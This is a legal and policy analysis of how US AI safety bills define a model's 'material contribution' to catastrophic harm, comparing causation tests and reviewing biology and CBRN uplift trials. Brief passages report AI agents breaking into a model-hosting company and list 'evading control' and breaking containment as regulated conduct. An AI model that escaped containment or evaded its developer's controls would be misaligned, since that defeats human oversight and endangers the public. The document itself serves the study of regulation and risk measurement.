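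Mowshowitz found the threshold much too high. He cited the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, and argued that such an incident "would not trigger anything" without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That overstates the gap in the AEGIS draft, which Cimino said would require developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Mowshowitz's point is stronger when applied to the power to block a model, since a smaller attack can be good evidence that a worse one is possible, even if it does not make one imminent.

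Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported the promised revision on October 20. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The outline changes Anthropic's position on state laws, though it is not a redraft of the bill. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says that federal law would set minimum requirements and states could adopt stricter ones. Companies that complied with the new rules would remain liable under tort law.

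One of Amodei's proposals would let the government block a model if its capabilities exceeded set limits and safeguards had not improved to match. An official applying such a rule would not have to predict 50 deaths or decide what the model would contribute to them. Whoever set the limits would still have to judge which capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, but could do so before any particular emergency.

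### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its definition is close to California's but treats help with cyberattacks differently. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a summary of the bill, describes a risk that a frontier model "materially contributes" to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. The listed conduct includes helping to develop or release a "cyber weapon", if that help is not otherwise publicly available.

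This item could cover the hospital attack even though a man directed it. If A wrote new malicious code for him, A probably helped develop a cyber weapon. If A only explained how to misuse the hospital's own administrative software, the parties could dispute whether there was a weapon. The summary also lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the bill would cover some attacks that SB 53 covers and some that SB 53 doesn't.

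The FRONTIER Act would also give the definition more legal force. According to BillTrack50's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers adequately reduced such risks. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. This comparison requires estimating how much the model would add to the danger, which is harder than finding that its contribution would be more than trivial.

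LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1 Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws less strict than its own rules, and it would expand incident reporting. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and if the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced.

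Senators have worked on a separate bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. In October, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* still described a bill from Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz as a draft.

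The Senate proposal reported in September relied on a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). An official could demand that proof without attributing any deaths to a model. But if the duty covered only catastrophic harms, the bill would still need a rule for when a model's part in a harm was large enough to count.

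| Text | Causal phrase | Conduct required of the model | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Developer's activity will "materially contribute" | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading control | Risk assessments, disclosure and incident reports |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53, as Morrison Foerster reads it | Same as SB 53, on that reading | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
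| FRONTIER Act (pending; sponsor's summary) | Model "materially contributes" | As in SB 53, but help with a weapon must not be otherwise publicly available, and "cyber weapon" is added | Outside assessments of the largest developers; emergency orders from Commerce |
| AEGIS draft (under revision) | Threshold taken from California law, according to Cimino | Biological weapon, cyberattack or evading the developer's controls, as CNA reports | Court order to block a model if the risk is imminent |

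## Legal tests for whether one factor caused a harm

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", so a judge applying it would probably start with the causal tests courts already use. These tests usually give the same answer when a harm has one obvious cause, but different answers when several causes combine, as nearly always happens when someone uses an AI model to hurt people.

### The but-for test and the two fires

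Under the but-for test, a factor caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This is the ordinary test of factual cause in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US tort law published by the American Law Institute. A but-for cause need not be the only cause. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court gives the example of a man with several diseases who is given poison and dies. The poison is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it, even if the diseases also played a part.

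To apply the test, a court has to imagine what would have happened without the disputed conduct, which can be hard to specify. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, discuss a driver who was going ten miles an hour over the speed limit. If he had not been speeding, he might have driven at the limit, driven more slowly or spent the day playing golf. Courts usually change only the detail in dispute and keep the rest as it was.

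In a negligence claim, the but-for test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault. A victim's family might have to show that nobody would have died if the developer had installed a better filter. SB 53's clause refers to the developer's activity, whether or not it was careless, so a judge could instead consider what would have happened without the model at all. That would make the test easier to pass under SB 53 than in the family's claim.

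The classic problem for the but-for test is a house that burns down when two fires merge, each large enough to destroy it alone. The house would have burned even if one of the fires had never started, so neither fire is a but-for cause, and two people who had each carelessly started one could both escape liability. Courts have generally rejected this result. In Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a railway's liability because its fire was a "material element" in the destruction of the plaintiff's property.

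Some people defend the test by describing the harm in more detail. They say that without the first fire, the house would not have burned at exactly that moment or left that pattern of debris. Wright and Puppe object that this method can make anything a cause. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury. In the hospital case, the state could argue that without chatbot A, the attack would not have happened at that minute with those commands. But the threshold concerns deaths, and the patients might have died in a slightly different attack.

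### The substantial factor test in California

California courts use the substantial factor test, which can cover both fires. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it played more than a trivial part in producing the harm. The Supreme Court of California made it the state's general test for causation in negligence cases in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991).

The case concerned Damechie Mitchell, a 12-year-old who could not swim. He drowned on an outing with another family after their 14-year-old son took him into deep water on a paddleboard and tipped it over. The trial judge gave the jury a but-for instruction that used the term "proximate cause". The jury found the family negligent but decided that their negligence was not a proximate cause of the death.

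The Supreme Court of California disapproved the instruction, largely because of its wording. In one study, 23 percent of participants misunderstood "proximate cause", and some thought it meant "approximate cause". The court also worried that jurors would look for the cause closest to the harm in time or space. The same mistake would help an AI developer, since a user's actions are usually closer to the deaths than a chatbot's answers.

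The but-for comparison still applies in most cases under the new test. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have "contributed to the harm" and that is more than remote or trivial. An optional sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Under the accompanying notes, judges should omit this sentence when independent causes were each sufficient, as with the two fires, but omitting it elsewhere may be an error. California's ordinary test is therefore the but-for test plus a requirement that the contribution be more than remote or trivial.

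The Supreme Court of California's *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997) shows how small a contribution can count as a legal cause. Charles Rutherford worked at a naval shipyard for 40 years and died of lung cancer. Owens-Illinois had made one of the asbestos products used there, and a jury assigned it 1.2 percent of the fault. The court held that a contribution need only be "more than negligible or theoretical" to count as a cause, which is a separate question from how to divide the damages.

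In asbestos cancer cases, nobody could prove which fibers had started the cancer. The Supreme Court of California therefore allowed plaintiffs to show that a product was a substantial factor in the victim's risk of developing the disease, without showing that its fibers were among those that produced the tumor. Plaintiffs still had to prove the contribution to risk as a reasonable medical probability.

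The word "substantial" helps a court dismiss a claim against someone who contributed almost nothing to the harm, such as a person who throws a lighted match into a forest fire. It has also helped defendants in ways that California's judges did not intend. Some have admitted, in effect, that the harm would not have happened without them, but argued that their part was too small to be substantial. The court criticised this argument in both cases.

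### Why the Restatement abandoned "substantial factor"

The American Law Institute used the phrase "substantial factor" in its first two Restatements of tort law, but dropped it from the rules on factual cause in the third, published in 2010. According to Wright and Puppe, the earlier versions had confused causation with legal responsibility for 75 years. Physical facts determine whether a fire helped burn a house, but deciding if its role was important enough to justify liability is partly a value judgment. A jury that answers "not substantial" might mean that the fire did nothing or that it did too little to matter.

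The Restatement (Third) uses the but-for test and has a separate rule for cases like the two fires. Under that rule, each of several acts counts as a factual cause if, without the others, it would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time. The Restatement covers trivial contributions of this kind in its rules on the scope of liability, which determine how far responsibility extends.

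The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) followed this approach in Doull v. Foster, a claim over medical treatment. It called the substantial factor test "unnecessarily confusing" and abandoned it even for cases with multiple sufficient causes. Creedon and Gazda (2021) point out in *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor* that the change did not extend to cases about toxic substances. California has kept the phrase "substantial factor".

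Wright and Puppe argue that "contribution" restates the causal question and that "material" adds a test of importance. The same criticism applies to SB 53's wording. A regulator who decides that a model's contribution was not material should therefore explain whether the model made no difference to the harm or made a difference that the law should ignore.

### Wright's NESS test

Richard Wright, an American law professor, proposed a test in 1985 that deals with the two fires without asking how important either was. He developed it from the work of the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition *c* was a cause of a harm *h* if there is a set of conditions *S* for which all of the following are true:

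- Every condition in *S*, including *c*, actually existed.
- Together, the conditions in *S* were sufficient to produce *h* under the laws of cause and effect.
- The conditions left in *S* after removing *c* were not sufficient.

The set *S* can leave out some of what happened. Let *F1* and *F2* be the two fires, and let *O* be the other things needed to burn the house, such as oxygen and dry fuel. The first fire was a cause because {*F1*, *O*} was sufficient to burn the house and *O* alone was not. The second fire was a cause for the same reason, using {*F2*, *O*}. The but-for test fails because it uses only the full set {*F1*, *F2*, *O*}, and the house still burns if either fire is removed from that set.

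The NESS test also covers causes that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. Suppose three equal fires merge and destroy a house, and any two of them would have been enough. Each fire is a cause because it forms a sufficient set with one of the others, and that set would not be sufficient without it.

If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, the second is not a cause, even though it could have burned the house down otherwise. Likewise, if an attacker has already shut down a hospital network before a second chatbot offers to help, that chatbot is not a cause of the shutdown.

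Wright counts a small fire as a cause even when it joins one that was already large enough to do the damage. He includes the large fire in the set of conditions sufficient for the damage only as a fire of "at least" a certain size, so the small fire is needed to complete the set. Puppe disagrees and rejects this device. Many disputes about AI would raise the same question, since a capable attacker may already have had enough help when a model added a little more. Under Wright's version, even that small addition could count as a cause.

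The NESS test is hard to apply to harms that don't follow reliable causal laws. Oxygen, fuel and a flame will burn a house under known conditions, but no such law connects a set of chatbot answers to a successful attack by a particular man. NESS also has no minimum size for a cause. The hospital's electricity supply could count as one, so the word "materially" would still have to exclude some contributions.

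Another objection is that the test may rely on the idea it is supposed to explain. In an example from Wright and Puppe, a woman drinks a lethal poison that has no antidote, but someone beheads her before it takes effect. The poison guaranteed her death without causing it. Wright excludes the poison because the process by which it kills was never completed, but a critic can reply that identifying such a process already requires knowing what causes what. Fumerton and Kress (2001) examine this difference between guaranteeing a result and causing it in *Causation and the Law*. They also thought that none of Wright's earlier critics had undermined the core of his theory.

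Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly do so once they learn of it, though he is not a neutral source. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* calls the test a promising alternative that Scottish courts "would do well to consider", which suggests that they had not yet adopted it.

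### Material contribution in English law

English law has one rule for material contribution to harm and another for material contribution to the risk of harm. Both come partly from Scottish appeals to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw (1956) established that a defendant can be liable for materially contributing to a harm. Wardlaw, a steelworker, developed a lung disease after years of breathing silica dust. Much of the dust came from a hammer, and his employer had no known way to prevent it. The rest came from grinders whose dust extraction the employer had failed to maintain. Wardlaw could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust, but he won because it had materially contributed to his disease. Lord Reid treated any contribution as material unless it was negligible.

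The rule is easiest to justify when harm builds up from many small doses, but in Bailey v. Ministry of Defence (2008) the Court of Appeal applied it to a single event. A hospital patient choked on her vomit because poor care and an illness that was nobody's fault had left her too weak to clear it. She won because the poor care had contributed more than negligibly to her weakness. Lawyers still dispute whether such cases are exceptions to the but-for test or satisfy it when properly analysed. Bailey is more useful than Wardlaw for the hospital attack, in which several kinds of help led to one shutdown.

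The rule about risk began with McGhee v. National Coal Board (1972). McGhee worked in hot, dusty brick kilns and had to cycle home unwashed because his employer provided no showers, and he developed dermatitis. His doctors could say that washing would have reduced the risk, but not that it would probably have prevented the disease. The House of Lords still allowed his claim.

In Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after inhaling asbestos while working for several employers. Medical experts could not determine which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that a worker could succeed against any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased his risk. English courts treat this as a narrow exception. A broader rule would let many people recover damages from defendants who had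 endangered them but may not have caused their harm.

Before release, a developer can assess only how much its model might increase the danger, so SB 53's clause works much like the rule about risk. The clause is worded slightly differently, however, because it covers a risk that the developer's activity will contribute to deaths or injuries, whereas McGhee's employer contributed to a risk.

After an attack, the wording fits Bonnington better, because the activity must have contributed to the harm that occurred. A judge who accepted proof of increased risk alone would need a reason to extend the exception. Rutherford is a California precedent for accepting such proof, but the court relied on the unknown biology of cancer. Investigators of a cyberattack, by contrast, may have chat logs and network records that show which advice the attacker used.

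### *Burrage* and the choice of verb

The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide in *Burrage* whether a death "results from" a drug when it was one of several in the victim's body. Joshua Banka died in 2010 after taking heroin, oxycodone and other drugs. Marcus Burrage had sold him the heroin. Federal law required a sentence of at least 20 years if death resulted from the use of a drug the defendant had unlawfully distributed.

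Two medical experts testified that heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. One said that death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jurors that a contributing cause was enough, and they convicted Burrage.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that part of the conviction. It held that "results from" ordinarily requires a but-for cause, and illustrated this with baseball. If a team wins 1–0 on its first batter's home run, the victory results from that home run. If the team wins 5–2, the same home run contributed, but nobody would say the victory resulted from it. The court did not decide how to treat two independently sufficient causes, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

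The justices pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. SB 53 does use "contribute", which is the best argument for a weak reading of the clause, under which any more than trivial part in the harm would count. Elsewhere, SB 53 covers a theft of model weights that "results in" death or injury and a loss of control "causing" either. If "materially contribute" also required a but-for cause, legislators would have had little reason to choose a third expression.

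The exclusion for publicly accessible information also supports the weak reading. An attacker who could easily have found the same information elsewhere would often have succeeded without the model. A general but-for requirement would already exclude many of those cases, so legislators would have had less need for a separate exclusion.

The U.S. Supreme Court has listed California among the states that accept a substantial or contributing factor as a cause, even in criminal cases. In *People v. Carney*, the Supreme Court of California later held that two men had proximately caused a death although neither had fired the fatal shot.

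A strong reading of "materially contribute" would require a but-for contribution, meaning one without which the harm would not have happened. The developer would have to show the risk of such a contribution before release, and the state would have to prove one afterwards. The best support for this reading is California's jury instruction, which uses "contributed" to define a substantial factor but in most cases still requires but-for causation. Legislators who wrote "materially contribute" in a California statute may have expected judges to apply the same approach.

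Developers could add that the weak reading does not specify how much help is too much. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or 5, and answered "Who knows." In the hospital case, chatbot A makes success 150 percent more likely for an attacker without AI, but only 20 percent more likely for one who already has model B. The weak reading does not specify which figure to use, or whether 20 percent is material.

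The text of SB 53 favours the weak reading. *Burrage* does not bind a California court interpreting a state law. The Supreme Court also preferred the defendant's interpretation in that case partly because of a rule about ambiguous criminal statutes, and SB 53's penalties are civil. Still, a judge could adopt the definition in California's jury instruction without treating *contribute* as a synonym for *result*, and most disputes would then depend on the but-for comparison.

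### Chatbot A under each test

The attacker in the hospital case used both chatbot A and model B. Of every 100 attackers like him, 30 succeed with both and 25 succeed with B alone. If adding A never turns a success into a failure, 5 of the 30 who succeed with both needed A. That is one in six, well below the "more likely than not" standard that a civil claimant usually has to meet.

The answer changes if the attacker could not have used B. A alone raises the number of successes from 10 to 25, so 15 of the 25, or 60 percent, would not have happened without A. Some courts accept group figures like these as evidence if a factor has at least doubled the risk. Either calculation could be wrong for this attacker. If his records showed that B's advice had failed for a week and A had then found the only way into the network, A would probably be a but-for cause despite the group figures.

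The table assumes that the shutdown killed all 60 patients. It covers only A's factual role in the deaths, not whether the attacker's choice was a superseding cause that relieved A's developer of responsibility.

| Test | Result for A | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for, including "results from" as in *Burrage* | Probably fails | He still had B, and the group's success rates are a fair guide to his chances |
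| California's substantial factor test, with the optional sentence | Probably fails | Same as for the but-for test |
| California's substantial factor test, without that sentence | Passes | A and B operated independently, each was sufficient for him, and A's part was more than trivial |
| NESS | Passes | He used A's answers, and they completed a set of conditions sufficient for the shutdown |
| Material contribution to the harm | Passes | A's answers played more than a negligible part, and the court applies the rule to a single attack |
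| Material contribution to the risk | Passes only if a court extends the exception | Nobody can establish what A contributed to this attack, and the increase in his chance of success was material |

If the attacker consulted A and ignored its answers, the success rates for the group would stay the same. A would fail both the NESS test and the test of material contribution to the harm, because the attacker used nothing A provided.

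## Measuring a model's contribution in capability tests

A model's contribution is the difference between what happens with the model and what happens in a baseline situation without it. Without chatbot A, the hospital's attacker might have had only a search engine, another company's chatbot or a skilled friend, and A's measured contribution depends on which of these is the baseline. Developers who test their models have to choose a baseline, and California's texts give them only partial guidance.

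### Help that was available elsewhere

SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude some information that people could have found without the model. SB 1047 required the other source to be something other than a covered model, while SB 53 does not allow it to be a foundation model of any kind. SB 53 does not explain the stricter rule. Without that rule, if several companies' chatbots gave the same instructions for making a nerve agent, each company could say that the instructions were available from the others, and they would count against none of them.

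The distinction between foundation models and other sources is not entirely clear. AGORA's copy of the act defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins does not fit this definition, so its published results could count as an alternative source. A web page where somebody has posted a chatbot's answer might also count. An Assembly committee noticed a similar gap in SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53's wording does not close it. As people post more AI-written text online, developers may be able to exclude more of what their models produce.

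Advice a model tailors to one person raises the same difficulty as a weapon design it assembles from several published articles. Suppose chatbot A can describe 40 published flaws in network equipment. The attacker describes the hospital's system, and A picks the two flaws that apply and lists them in the order to use them. Although each flaw is public, nobody has published that selection for that hospital, so SB 53's exclusion probably does not apply. SB 1047's exclusion might have applied if an ordinary person could have got the same selection from a small chatbot.

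A's developer could argue that the "information" is the list of flaws and that arranging it adds nothing. That seems a poor reading, since a consultant's advice can be valuable even when the underlying facts are in a library. It also leaves out troubleshooting. If the attacker's first attempt fails and A explains why, the explanation depends on what he did, so it could not have been public beforehand.

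A developer can check whether an answer is public by searching for it, but this will not show whether people succeed more often with the model. Even when the facts are public, the model may help people a great deal by finding the right ones quickly.

### Baselines in company policies

Companies use the term *marginal risk* for the risk a model adds over a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use: human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. At least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors.

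Some of these frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. The table lists these clauses as Williams and colleagues describe them.

| Company and version | When the company may relax its safeguards | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another model has high or critical capability without comparable safeguards | The overall risk of severe harm must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer |
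| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer has passed, or will soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic would call for US regulation to reduce the total risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security | The clause concerns levels of security |

Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026, and OpenAI was revising its own by August, so neither clause is necessarily still in force.

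OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* measures one biological and chemical risk tier against the tools available in 2021. A company can therefore use an old baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a current one to decide how strongly to protect it. Meta's February 2025 framework went further, classing a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". This is a but-for test in which every rival's product remains available.

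The argument for these clauses is that expensive safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another model that has none. If anyone can download model B, an attacker blocked by a strict filter on chatbot A may just use B instead.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this judgment reliably. A company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as it appears, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not raise the total risk. Companies struggle to establish how capable even their own models are, and rivals may keep their safeguards secret. The reasoning also depends on the assumption that models don't make each other more dangerous. That assumption fails in the hospital case, where attackers succeed 25 percent of the time with either model alone and 30 percent with both.

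SB 53 does not prevent a company from including such a clause. It requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and a developer that relaxes its safeguards under a clause in that framework is still following it.

The choice of baseline matters more as models accumulate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose attackers succeed 10 percent of the time without AI, and each of ten successive models raises that rate by 3 percentage points. Every model looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but attackers using the tenth succeed 40 percent of the time, 30 points above the baseline without AI.

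Comparing each model with a fixed baseline without AI would show the rise from 10 to 40 percent, but it would also attribute all 30 points to the tenth developer, although nine earlier models had already produced 27 of them. The fixed baseline is better for a regulator deciding how dangerous the market has become. A court deciding what the tenth model contributed to one attack would have more reason to consider what the attacker could have used instead. Developers could report both figures, but according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines*, their policies don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

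### Three ways to express uplift

Uplift is the increase in people's success at a task that comes from access to a model. Let *p0* be the success rate at the baseline and *p1* the rate with the model. There are three common ways to compare them:

- Risk difference = *p1* − *p0*
- Risk ratio = *p1* / *p0*
- Attributable fraction = (*p1* − *p0*) / *p1*, which equals 1 − 1 / risk ratio

The attributable fraction is the proportion of successes with the model that are in excess of the baseline. For chatbot A compared with no AI, it is (25 − 10) / 25, or 60 percent. The table applies all three measures to the hypothetical hospital case and to a hypothetical weapon that almost nobody manages to build.

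| Comparison | Baseline rate | Rate with model | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against no AI | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 | 60% |
| A added to B | 25% | 30% | 5 points | 1.2 | 17% |
| A model that helps with a rare weapon | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9 | 89% |

The rare weapon has the largest risk ratio and the smallest risk difference. Before release, the risk difference is usually more useful, because multiplying it by the expected number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. If 1,000 people tried to build the weapon, the model would add eight successes. After a successful attack, the attributable fraction is closer to what a court needs, because the question is then whether the model made that success possible.

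Chatbot A appears twice in the table, with fractions of 60 and 17 percent, because the attacker had both A and B. Each model appears to contribute a lot if it is counted first and little if it is counted second. Shapley shares avoid the need to choose an order by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order.

SB 53's exclusion for public information gives some guidance on which figure to use for A. The exclusion leaves every foundation model out of the comparison, so a judge might think it odd to let a developer bring rival models back in through the word "materially", and would then use 60 percent. But the exclusion covers only information, and a judge who treats "materially contribute" as a but-for test would have to assume the attacker still had B, which gives 17 percent.

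### What uplift trials have found

The success rates in the hospital case are invented. To measure real ones, researchers give a model to one group of people and the baseline tools to another, then compare their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind in a physical laboratory, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous content.

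Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome measured was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with the models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. They later calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

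The models seemed to help more with the earlier stages. About 69 percent of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a language model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). That converts to an attributable fraction of about 30 percent (range −35 to 62 percent). A negative fraction means people did worse with the model.

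The 30 percent figure does not mean that a language model would account for 30 percent of the deaths in a biological attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to obtain the materials, join the steps together and release what he had made. The trial did not measure a model's effect on any of that, or estimate how many people an attack would kill. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for frontier models.

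People using similar models did far better on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and design tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had results on four of the sets from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with models beat these experts on three.

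Converting 4.16 into an attributable fraction would be risky. Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest gain on any single question set was roughly fourfold, so the overall figure is probably not a simple ratio of success rates. It may be an odds ratio, which exaggerates the risk ratio when success is common. The gap between the two studies is still striking, and because both used models from mid-2025, most of it probably comes from the tasks. A chatbot can more easily improve people's answers about a laboratory procedure than their ability to carry it out. In Hong's trial, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

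Anthropic had already used trials of this kind to make release decisions. According to Zhang and colleagues, its tests of Claude 4 in May 2025 found notable uplift in plans to acquire biological weapons. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledged it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required these safeguards. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. Samples that small may be enough to justify caution, but they are weak evidence of how much a model contributes.

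The largest of the recent studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested an unreleased model at Amazon by having 527 non-experts write attack plans. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Some participants used only public tools, some used the model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

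Gupta and colleagues found material uplift, as they defined it, only for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and a repeat test showed no material uplift. The goal in each scenario was to cause 100 or more casualties or to smuggle nuclear material, but the results are experts' opinions of written plans, and nobody tested whether the plans would have worked.

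In each of the four fields, the experts rated between 19 and 69 percent of the model-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction or better. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without much improving plans over what people produce with public tools. SB 53 lists "expert-level assistance" with such weapons as a kind of conduct and separately requires a material contribution, so evidence for one does not establish the other.

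In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial that used a rival model as the baseline. The company gave ten novices its own open-weight model, Beam, and gave ten others Kimi K3, another open model. They had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Kimi users scored 6.6 points on average and Beam users 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points.

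Reflection AI concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift. The low scores are reassuring, but the trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure the uplift from either model. It can only compare the two models, and the comparison is weak because each group had ten people. A developer relying on SB 53's exclusion could not use this comparison, because Kimi K3 is itself a foundation model.

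For hacking, which is closer to the hospital case, many tests measure what an AI system can do by itself. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novices in hacking contests, describes earlier work that used quizzes, simulated attacks and comparisons with human experts. Such scores are a poor measure of uplift. In Zhang's study, language models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so a model's own score may overstate what a beginner can get from it. The score could also understate what a skilled hacker can get from the model, if the hacker notices its mistakes.

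### The doubling-of-risk rule

Some courts accept evidence about groups as proof of causation if it shows that the defendant's conduct more than doubled the risk. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law used this standard to rule against families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects.

The rule follows from the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases among exposed people that are in excess of the baseline. When the risk ratio is above 2, that share is more than half. A court then infers that any one case is more likely than not to be an excess case, which meets the usual civil standard of proof. Chatbot A passes when compared with no AI, with a ratio of 2.5, but fails when added to B, with a ratio of 1.2. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 also fails, although its interval extends well past 2.

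The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object to using an attributable fraction to infer how many successes depended on the exposure. The fraction measures how many more successes one group had than the other, and the two numbers can differ widely.

If 10 of 100 attackers would succeed without AI and 25 succeed with chatbot A, the simplest explanation is that A enabled 15 to succeed and the other 10 would have succeeded anyway. In that case, 15 of the 25 successes, or 60 percent, depended on A. But the success rates would be the same if A enabled 20 attackers to succeed and its bad advice caused 5 of the 10 who would have succeeded without it to fail. Then 20 of the 25 successes, or 80 percent, would have depended on A.

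When A joins B, the rates alone show only that somewhere between 17 and 100 percent of the successes could depend on A. The lower figure is correct only if A never turns a success into a failure. Trials suggest that models sometimes hurt performance. Hong and colleagues found that language models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, and in at least one field of Gupta's study, the effects on new plans and on revised plans had opposite signs.

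A factor can also contribute to a success that would have happened anyway. If A gets an attacker into the hospital's network on Monday and he would have found his own way in by Friday, he counts as a success in both groups, so the attributable fraction does not reflect A's help. But A still helped cause the attack that happened, which could be enough under the weak reading of "materially contribute".

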